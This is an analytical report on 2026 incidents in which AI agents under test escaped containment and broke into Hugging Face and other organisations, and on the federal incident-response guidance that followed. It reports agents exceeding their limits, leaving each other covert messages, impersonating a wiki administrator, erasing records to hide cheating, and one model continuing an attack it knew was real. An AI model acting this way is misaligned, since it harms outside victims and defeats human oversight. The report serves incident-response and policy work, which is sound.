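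By the standards of the usual response cycle, the responders did decent work, containing the damage, keeping the evidence and removing the weakness. But OpenAI then put the same models back to work on the same kind of test, and rebuilding a server could not remove what a model had learned in training. The agent that deleted Replit's database had posed this problem on a small scale, because there was no clean version of the agent to restore. OpenAI's case was worse because the research model had trained during weeks when agents were using the internal service to leave one another messages. After the rebuild, its agents soon found a new way to do so.

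Containing the models was slow too. On 19 July OpenAI's tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's own stores. Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its systems days earlier, but that did not stop them elsewhere.

By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work using the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down another copy.

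OpenAI acknowledges in the technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says that the leaders in charge of detection and response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The alarms worked, but the people who received them had no rule for telling a test from an escape in progress. OpenAI's account is better evidence than anything available in May for the claim that agents require new warning signs.

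### Safeguards that stopped the defenders

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a fairly standard response. The company closed the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The attack had run over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

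The intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 actions, which Hugging Face used AI to read in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines.

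The complaint is strong because OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards for the test, while Hugging Face, the victim, could not get past the safeguards on the models it tried. Hugging Face did not name the providers and said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised organizations to choose and check a model they can run in-house before an incident, which also keeps stolen credentials from leaving their own systems. That is practical for an AI company with its own computing hardware, but much less so for a small water utility.

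Providers could instead approve defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams wider access to its models' hacking abilities. Covino and colleagues want the federal government to arrange such access for its agencies, their contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Approval takes time, so a company that applies during a break-in may get it too late.

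Not knowing the source also made the clean-up harder. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, drawing on an industry post-mortem, reports that the agents had scattered code from the hacking test across the company's systems. The code looked much like a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence. When Hugging Face's staff could not tell whether they had found test code or a rootkit, they rebuilt the system. They might have rebuilt less if they had known from the start that the intruder was taking a test.

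### What the authorities did

Hugging Face reported the hack to law enforcement before it knew whose agent was responsible. Axios cites a Reuters report that the FBI heard about the hack before OpenAI noticed it. The FBI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the bureau tried to find the agent's operator.

The 2015 information-sharing law protects against lawsuits over a first report to CISA, but not over one to the FBI. Hugging Face may have told both agencies.

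After OpenAI's announcement, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that by 5 August the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures it had not made public. Lawmakers called this approach ad hoc.

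CISA seems to have made no public statement about the July incident. Its first visible step was voluntary guidance on securing AI test environments, which it led with the National Security Agency. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported on the guidance on 16 October, almost three months after OpenAI's announcement. CISA may have helped the companies privately, but it left public warnings to other organisations. On 24 July OT-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for operators of industrial equipment, sent its members an advisory, *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), which said OT-ISAC had confirmed no direct relevance to industrial systems. Three days later the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published emergency guidance with a checklist of steps for that week, month and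 quarter.

On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House subcommittee that oversees CISA, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to request a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. They also took up Hugging Face's complaint, writing that safeguards can fail to prevent misuse and also keep network defenders from using the models. The letter did not demand documents or set a deadline.

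Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked OpenAI for its logs, and on 2 September he called its reply insufficient because the company had not released them. A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) gave OpenAI until 24 September to list every case in which its agents had escaped and acted without authorisation. A bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require AI companies to remain able to shut down, slow or suspend their models.

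The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts in other states sent the toughest letter, on 3 August. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop all such hacking tests until it could show that it ran them responsibly. Stopping the tests has a drawback, because they are how a developer finds out, before customers get a model, that it can hack.

### More break-ins come to light

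OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, a rival developer, to check its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's search of records from 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day, it had found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, with the earliest case dating from April.

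Anthropic had told the three models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live by mistake. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then convinced itself otherwise. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic considers the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is a fair description of the research model's case, but it is harder to accept for Opus 4.7.

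Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. This was the same kind of attack as the PyTorch case in CISA's playbook, but the attacker was a model that thought it was taking part in an exercise.

Anthropic began notifying the three organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and at the end of the month it was still trying to contact the third. Under the playbook, CISA may identify and notify victims, which could help an AI company that discovers it has broken into another organisation's network. Anthropic did not say whether it had asked CISA for help.

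Britain's AI Security Institute had a smaller incident. In a 4 August statement on tests by outside organisations, OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave agents internet access but did not tell them clearly how they could use it. The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August. The institute contained its agents much faster than OpenAI had contained its own, though the incident involved far less activity.

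Irregular, a testing firm that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a test. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. Meta also disclosed a case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported on 7 September that OpenAI had known for weeks, without disclosing it, that its agents had used the wiki as a message board. Two days earlier, OpenAI had promised to share a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

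On 25 September, one day after Blumenthal's deadline, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the company's disclosure that the possible victims included governments. It is unclear whether the disclosure was connected to the deadline. "May have gone after" could mean anything from a few unusual requests to a serious break-in attempt.

Former officials had warned of this in August. In Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, suggested that an accident could start with an agent that a government agency had authorised to test its own defences. Ellen Boehm of the security firm Keyfactor put the odds of a comparable federal incident at seven in ten but did not explain how she reached that figure.

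### The July case under CISA's playbook

CISA's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident covers harm to AI systems but does not separately cover harm caused by them. Hugging Face's case would probably qualify anyway, because the company hosts AI models and training data.

If the solutions had been on a shoe retailer's server, the same agents could have broken in the same way, and the retailer would have had an ordinary cyber incident, which the playbook does not cover. Some of Anthropic's three cases may have been like this. Whether the playbook applies therefore depends on the victim's business, even though the useful warning for other organizations is about the agent.

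The phrase "without lawful authority", which made it doubtful that the Replit deletion counted as an incident, is fairly easy to apply to the Hugging Face break-in. The company had not let the agents in, and the credentials they used belonged to other people. The phrase is harder to apply to what happened inside OpenAI. In May, agents there had begun leaving one another messages. They used credentials OpenAI had given them and did not exploit any flaw. This early sign of trouble was well worth sharing, but it might not have counted as an incident.

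Both companies could have filled in most of the playbook's checklist.

| Checklist heading | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, late July |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A confirmed intrusion by an autonomous agent | An intrusion by its own models during a test |
| How someone first detected it | Monitoring software that uses AI | An internal security alert |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws in how it processed datasets | A previously unknown flaw in outside software |
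| Affected AI systems | Awkward: the intruder took data and credentials, and no model was the target | Awkward: the models were the source |
| Affected users or victims | Still under investigation | Hugging Face and the owners of four other accounts |
| Broader impacts | No sign of tampering with public models | No sign of wider harm to the other services |
| Mitigations | Rebuilt machines and replaced credentials | Stopped the test and deactivated the research model |
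| Attribution | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Technical data | A log of more than 17,000 actions | Records of the agents' actions and written reasoning |

The item that fits best is the list of outside systems the model may have had direct access to, since it shows whom to warn. For OpenAI, the list grew from Hugging Face on 21 July to include four more services a week later, along with various public web tools that the agents had used without breaking into them. OpenAI would have left the list almost empty before the test, so a company should fill it in from network records rather than from the test's design.

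The request for a malicious prompt doesn't fit this case well, because OpenAI wrote the prompt itself and it contained no trick. A reader would have learned much more from the agents' messages to one another.

Of the nine headings, the attacker's identity fits this incident worst. Hugging Face could have described the intruder's tools and decoys, but not who it was. OpenAI could have answered, but only by naming itself as the attacker, and few company lawyers would approve that on the first morning. The 2015 law stops agencies from using shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, but that protection may not cover breaking into someone else's servers. Hugging Face most needed to know whether the agent was still running and who could switch it off, and none of the headings covers either question.

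A report to CISA might still have helped. CISA accepts unconfirmed suspicions, and Hugging Face suspected a leading AI lab. There are only a few such labs, and most had worked with CISA on the playbook. If Hugging Face had found the name of the OpenAI machine by 16 July, a CISA official could have called each lab that day and given them the name. OpenAI might then have stopped its agents three days earlier, which would also have prevented the loss of its own secrets on 19 July. CISA would have needed someone free to make the calls, which was less certain in 2026 than when the playbook came out.

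It is not known whether anyone used the playbook. Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's statement of 21 July mention neither the playbook nor CISA, but this is weak evidence that it went unused, because companies can report to CISA in confidence. OpenAI had taken part in the Reston exercise and helped write the playbook. Hugging Face was not on CISA's list for the exercise.

Most of the people Nextgov/FCW interviewed did not think autonomous agents had made the government's existing security playbooks obsolete. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress said such an attack would play out much like one by a human at a keyboard. The interviewees saw speed and scale as the main differences. Their view seems right for the victim, since Hugging Face removed the intruder with familiar methods before it knew what the intruder was. It is less convincing for the company running the agent, since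 OpenAI also followed familiar methods on 5 July and its agents were loose three days later.

### Laws that probably did not require a report

Covino and colleagues found no federal requirement to report incidents involving a company's internal models. They thought the incident probably also fell below the reporting thresholds of three state laws on advanced AI: California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. If so, a company could keep an incident this serious to itself. They add that even when a report is compulsory, the laws require little more than a summary.

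There is a simpler reason for the New York and Illinois laws. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that they take effect only at the start of 2027, while California's had been in force since January 2026.

California's law leaves some room for the opposite view. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt in July. But it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide cheating, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception. A regulator could build a case on these facts, but it would still have to show the greater risk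 of catastrophe. Covino and colleagues would probably expect the case to fail on that point.

The state attorneys general relied on other laws, writing that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, which concern the harm itself rather than whether the company reported it. Such a threat can make companies more careful with their tests, but also slower to admit what their agents have done.

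Covino and colleagues recommend a standard procedure for reporting incidents with internal models, which would set out what to report, to whom and by when. CISA's playbook, which has a narrower purpose, covers what to report and to whom but sets no deadline. Covino and colleagues also propose an exchange in which the main AI developers and cloud companies would work together to detect and disrupt hacking agents. This could have allowed Hugging Face and OpenAI to share evidence between 16 and 20 July, when each was investigating without the other's.

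### OpenAI's new rules for stopping its models

In its technical report, OpenAI promises to define severity levels for misbehaving models, each with a required response. The triggers include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which OpenAI staff had seen by early July. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause a test, who must inform affected outsiders and who may approve a restart. NIST and the Coalition for Secure AI had already advised companies to make these decisions in advance.

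The company also showed more willingness to pause its work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It added that a central system could now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Such a system would have saved time in July once responders had decided to stop the tests, but it would have made no difference on 27 June, when the staff on call saw the activity and decided to let it run.

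## The October 2026 federal guidance on AI control incidents

On 16 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that exceed their instructions. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a new kind of event, the control incident, by what an agent did, whereas CISA's January 2025 playbook had defined an incident by the danger to a system or its information.

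NIST's contribution came from its AI centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier federal documents wrote "AI", but the practices are not limited to superhuman machines. An SI agent is a system that acts autonomously towards a specified goal, typically a generative model with software that gives it tools. The coding agent that deleted Replit's database would count as an SI agent.

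The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. According to Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), they were thinking especially of models that are not yet on the market and models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's July test involved an unreleased model and ran without the usual safeguards.

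### Ten practices in five stages

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel response readiness |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and protect the monitoring |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and stop unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and reinforce the containment before restarting agents |
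| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The stages closely follow NIST's ordinary incident response guide. The Prepare stage combines the Govern, Identify and Protect functions, and the agencies cross-reference many of the recommendations to NIST's cybersecurity framework. The main change is that reporting is a separate stage, with three of the ten practices, whereas in the general framework notifying people is part of Respond.

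The first practice is mostly containment engineering, such as limiting what agents can access, closing hidden channels between them, and building ways to stop them quickly.

A company that followed the table in order would restart its agents before telling the people those agents had harmed. The agencies probably did not intend this, since they want companies to consult the practices throughout an incident. But a tired response team is likely to treat a numbered list as a sequence, and a victim such as Hugging Face needs to be told while the agent is still running.

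### What counts as a control incident

In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set. These limits may be "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures", and they must be meant to define the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to harm anyone outside the company.

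The Replit deletion fits this definition well because the agent broke an explicit code freeze, a limit its operator had set. It was unclear whether the deletion met CISA's January 2025 definition, which depended on "lawful authority". The new definition is based on what the operator wanted, which is usually easier to establish than whether software can lack lawful authority.

In a footnote, the agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from the older category of cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target. An event can be either or both.

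| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal copies a hospital's records with a stolen password | No, because no agent acted | Yes |
| Hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward invoices to a stranger | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
| An agent told to compare steel prices buys $40,000 of steel through an account it is allowed to use | Yes | Probably not |
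| An agent runs a warehouse's lifting arms in an aisle its owner has closed | Yes | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose | No, because it exceeded no limit | No |

The steel and warehouse cases follow the agencies' examples, which include unauthorised financial transactions and the unauthorised movement of machinery. The agencies also list unauthorised contact with outsiders, which had already happened. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how the OpenAI agents that used a German wiki as a message board imitated one of its administrators by registering a username that looked identical but contained a Cyrillic "е". In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents invented human identities and used them for social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information). This kind of deception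 does not necessarily involve breaking into a computer, so without the new category it could easily go unrecorded.

The two categories overlap more than the footnote implies, because NIST's wider definition of a cybersecurity incident includes breaches of policy. If the steel buyer's employer has a policy on what agents may do with its accounts, the purchase arguably breaches it and is therefore also a cybersecurity incident. However, companies write acceptable-use policies for people, and it is unclear whether software can violate one. CISA's statute does not include breaches of policy, so the categories overlap less under its definition than under NIST's.

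A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming one. For example, a developer might discover that a test environment has had a live internet connection for a week, though no agent used it. Cybersecurity law has no such category, because it already counts an event that puts information in imminent jeopardy as an incident. A company could therefore have to log the same event as both a cybersecurity incident and a control near-miss.

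Most control incidents would also fall well short of a loss of control, which by RAND's definition has potentially catastrophic consequences. An agent that buys too much steel and stops when told has caused a control incident, but not a loss of control in RAND's sense. The lower threshold is sensible because people can learn from small failures while they can still correct them.

The agencies do not define "significant," which will make it hard to decide what to report. Agents often do slightly more than their users asked, such as editing a second file when told to edit one, and nobody wants a report for each of these.

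### Why the poisoned models don't count

The agencies treat actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed. On this view, an agent that obeys planted text is still following instructions, though from the wrong person. In-Q-Tel (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, listing backdoors and data poisoning as intentional AI incidents and unauthorised decisions as unintentional ones.

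An attacker caused every AI failure in the published American scenario and the French one, so none of them would be a control incident. The airport's camera system in the French scenario comes closest because it could order an evacuation by itself, but it was reacting to a trigger that an attacker had planted.

The French scenario would not be a control incident even without the attacker. If a faulty software update had caused the false alarm, the system would have made a serious mistake but stayed within its limits, because the airport had authorised it to evacuate the building on its own analysis. It would become a control incident if, for instance, a manager withdrew the system's authority on Day 5 and the system found another way to set off the sirens on Day 6.

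As the faulty update shows, a harmful mistake that an agent makes within its permissions, with no attacker and no damage to information, is not a control incident and usually not a cybersecurity incident either. The Japan AI Safety Institute's broader definition covers any unexpected behaviour beyond what society will tolerate, so it would include such a mistake.

Whether an incident is an attack or an uninstructed action, someone first has to stop the agent. The later work differs, which is a good reason to separate the two. After a prompt injection, investigators look for the person who planted the text and warn others who may have received it. After an uninstructed action, they examine the agent's goal, its permissions and the wording of its instructions.

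### Vague instructions, mixed causes and the first hours

The definition is easiest to apply when an operator has given clear instructions. The agencies recommend that instructions set out the task, its limits and any rules of engagement. This also makes it easier to tell afterwards whether an agent broke them.

When instructions are vague, whether an agent broke the rules depends on the "implicit" policies. Suppose a company tells an agent to find the cheapest flights for its staff, and the agent claims that they are students to get a discount, which nobody had forbidden. Most managers would say the agent should have known to be honest, but this would be less convincing from a manager who had praised the savings a week earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's case is a real example, because the institute had given its agents internet access without telling them clearly how they could use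 it. The operator also judges its own case, so it can interpret the implicit policies broadly to blame the model, or narrowly to avoid having an incident to report.

It can also be unclear who the operator is, and the agencies' list of definitions omits the term. In the July case, OpenAI built the models, wrote the instructions and ran the test. In the Replit case, Replit supplied the agent and its customer imposed the code freeze. The customer's limit surely should count, but a supplier could argue that only its own limits do.

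Human error complicates matters further. The agencies say that a control incident can involve an agent exploiting a weakness that someone introduced by mistake. But in one test, an OpenAI model broke into a real website because the fictional target had the same name as a real domain. If the model only attacked the name it was given, it did as it was told and the fault lay in the instruction, though the website's owner still suffered a cybersecurity incident. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 is a different case because it recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and continued. Attacking a real company surely breached an implicit limit of a simulated exercise.

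Attackers and agents can also share responsibility. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction for an office assistant to forward invoices, a filter blocks the message, and the assistant uses an administrator's password it finds to switch the filter off. The attacker did not mention the filter. The agencies say only that they would not treat an injected action as the "primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves this case open. But if telling an agent to pass a test does not amount to directing a break-in at Hugging Face, then, to be consistent, telling it to forward invoices should not amount to directing it to disable a filter. The event would then count as an attack followed by a control incident.

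In the first hours, responders will often not know which kind of event they are facing. They can usually establish fairly soon that an agent was the source, but to show that nobody directed it, they have to rule out a poisoned dataset or a planted instruction, which may take weeks. The French players learned about the poisoned data only in the last inject.

The definitions include no provisional category for events whose cause is unknown. A team that mistakes an agent's uninstructed action for an attack may replace every password and then restart the agent, which will do the same thing again. The opposite mistake may leave an intruder in the network while the team corrects the agent's instructions. It would be safer to work on both assumptions until the evidence rules one out, though this would add work during the busiest days of the response.

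### Severity scores and drills

Under the second practice, the agencies ask companies to establish indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. They say that which practices apply may depend on an incident's severity, but they do not supply a scale and list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work.

Until then, each developer has to write its own scale. Two reasonable scales can give the same incident very different scores, which would leave officials unable to compare the reports. Suppose an agent copies its own model's weights to a hidden location on its developer's network, and staff find the copy before anyone uses it. A company that scores harm to outsiders would rate this 1 out of 5, while one that scores damage to human oversight might rate it 4 and stop all its tests.

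The government has made a scoring template before. The *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* calculates a score for an ordinary cyber incident from a user's choices in categories such as functional impact. NCCIC, the federal cyber centre that produced it and later became part of CISA, called its values notional and advised organisations to adjust them. A similar template for control incidents, with a category for lost oversight, would have given companies a draft to correct.

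The agencies also recommend drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. Drills improve on discussion alone because only a timed drill could check OpenAI's claim that it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. A developer could have a tester imitate an agent that leaves messages on a shared server, without telling the on-call staff, and record how long the staff take to notice and what they decide. The drill would probably have to be unannounced to reproduce the mistake OpenAI's responders made on 27 June, when they mistook an early warning for a normal test.

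No company or agency seems to have announced a drill under the guidance by early December 2026. In *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government readiness in general, Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that checklists and response plans alone are not enough. They want agencies to hold realistic, military-style exercises that expose blind spots before an attack does.

### Evidence, notice and restarting

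The fifth practice, on collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, matters more in an AI control incident than in an ordinary break-in because the classification depends on the evidence. To show that an action was uninstructed, a company needs the agent's instructions, everything the agent read before it acted, and the exact version of the model. It also needs copies the agent could not alter, because OpenAI's models had sometimes tried to erase or change their records to hide cheating.

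The sixth practice covers shutting down undesired activity. Johnson reports that the agencies want companies to adopt policies on when to take a model or a test offline. The agencies also want senior executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after hearing about the risks. An executive can still approve a bad restart, like OpenAI's on 7 July, if nobody has understood what went wrong.

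The title of the seventh practice refers to verifying and strengthening the containment but does not mention repairing the model. That is realistic, because a developer may have no clean copy to restore. Until someone finds a way to correct the model, stronger containment is the main change a developer can make before restarting it.

The second practice has the most useful detail for affected parties. In it, the agencies ask developers to create channels for reports from outsiders whom the developers' agents may have harmed. If every major developer had run such a channel in July, Hugging Face could have sent the same short message to all of them, and OpenAI might have recognised its own agents sooner. The eighth practice, on coordinating with affected parties, covers contact from developers, who were slow to make it in several of the summer's cases, including the German wiki. Moody writes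 that OpenAI seems to have known about that incident many months before it became public, a longer delay than the weeks Nolan reported.

Notifying the government is still voluntary for private companies. But the law requires federal civilian agencies to notify and consult CISA about information security incidents, even on systems that a contractor runs, according to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. If an AI agent broke into a federal department's records, the department would have to report it, while the company that ran the agent could choose whether to do so.

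A company that does want to report an incident may not be legally protected when it does. The 2015 information-sharing law protects reports about cyber threats and weaknesses. A report on the Hugging Face break-in would largely qualify, but a report that an agent had bought too much steel probably would not. So protection is weakest for the kinds of report that are new to the government. The law was also due to expire again on 11 December, eight weeks after the agencies published the practices.

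### How others received the practices

Johnson called the guidance the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity advice yet on securing the environments where companies test AI models. Two days before the agencies published it, Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing compulsory. The agencies recommended that developers work with independent auditors and evaluators but did not require it.

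According to Johnson, critics also say that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established security firms as auditors. The criticism is only partly fair, because established firms know how to investigate a break-in but probably have fewer staff who have studied why a model ignores its instructions.

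Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The passage Johnson quotes from the guidance asks companies to test their control measures with both humans and AI systems before using them, and to use AI for this testing only where a mistake could not harm critical systems. Johnson presents the guidance as a warning against relying on AI monitors, but a company could follow that passage and still leave the daily monitoring to an AI.

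In its press release of 20 October, NSA (2026) changed the document's definition, describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". This wording could exclude events with no effect outside the developer, such as the messages OpenAI's agents left one another in May, though the full definition may well cover them. It could also include prompt injections, since users do not intend those either. A security team that read only the press release would misclassify some incidents.

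The sharpest objection is that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed, as Parnes (2026) argued on 3 December in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Ariel Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response for cloud services, and would benefit if potential victims spent more on preparation. The objection is still reasonable, because the agencies addressed the practices to organisations that run agents, and a company that has never trained a model can be the one that needs urgent help.

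In the agencies' defence, only the operator can stop the agent at its source, and two of the measures they recommend, inbound channels and coordination with affected parties, are largely meant to help victims. Victims can also use NIST's general guide to close the entry point and restore their systems. But the two recommended measures don't help if the operator has not noticed what its agent is doing, or if the victim cannot find out whose agent it is.

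A nine-question self-assessment by the security training organisation SANS is written from the victim's perspective and seems to draw on the Hugging Face break-in. One question is whether a company's plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company would then owe its own customers. Another is whether the company could switch to computing capacity it controls if its model provider refused to analyse the evidence. A utility could discuss both in an afternoon.

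### CISA's November alert on attackers' tools

On 30 November CISA issued *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about software that uses a language model and agents to automate parts of an attack. These agents were doing what their operators wanted. CISA names five such frameworks, including ARTEX, which the FBI describes as an autonomous penetration testing framework, meaning a tool for probing a network's defences. By November CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, though it does not say how many.

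These break-ins are cybersecurity incidents, not control incidents, because the attacker is the operator and gives the orders. But if a criminal told an agent to copy one company's files and it also attacked three others, the extra attacks would meet the definition of a control incident, because the agent would have exceeded the limits set by its operator. The criminal would be unlikely to report them.

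According to CISA, the frameworks allow attackers to move faster and reach more targets, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. Most of the advice is therefore familiar, such as installing security updates promptly, dividing networks into segments and keeping logs where an intruder cannot tamper with them. CISA also suggests watching for sudden bursts of activity and for security tools that have stopped working.

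The advice on rehearsal is more specific than the October recommendation. CISA wants organisations to write and regularly exercise playbooks for AI-assisted attacks, covering four situations:

- exploitation of a system that faces the internet;
- compromise of someone's identity or account;
- abuse of the permissions that programs use to communicate with one another;
- exposure of passwords and other secrets.

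The guidance also recommends that organisations name in advance the people who may carry out containment steps they have already approved and tested. That would save time at night or over a weekend, when the attack on Hugging Face took place. It also recommends that teams practise preserving evidence quickly, including disk images and memory contents.

Eddy (2026) reported the alert in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, a headline that would also have fit the July break-in. The two kinds of event look much alike to the victim, and an organisation that followed CISA's advice would be better prepared for either. The alert therefore provides some of the help that Parnes found missing from the October practices, though CISA wrote it for a different problem.

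The two cases differ, however, in how the victim can get the agent stopped. A criminal running ARTEX will not help, so the victim has to lock him out and call the police. A developer whose test has escaped will usually want to help, and could end the attack within minutes if the victim reaches the right person. Neither document gives victims a quick way to tell whether they are dealing with a criminal or a developer.

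The FBI may be in the best position to sort such calls. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports that FBI director Kash Patel promoted a six-step programme called Countershift on 1 December. One of its aims is to simplify reporting so that possible intrusions reach people who can respond immediately. In July, Hugging Face went to law enforcement early, but it and OpenAI still had to work out for themselves whose agent was involved.
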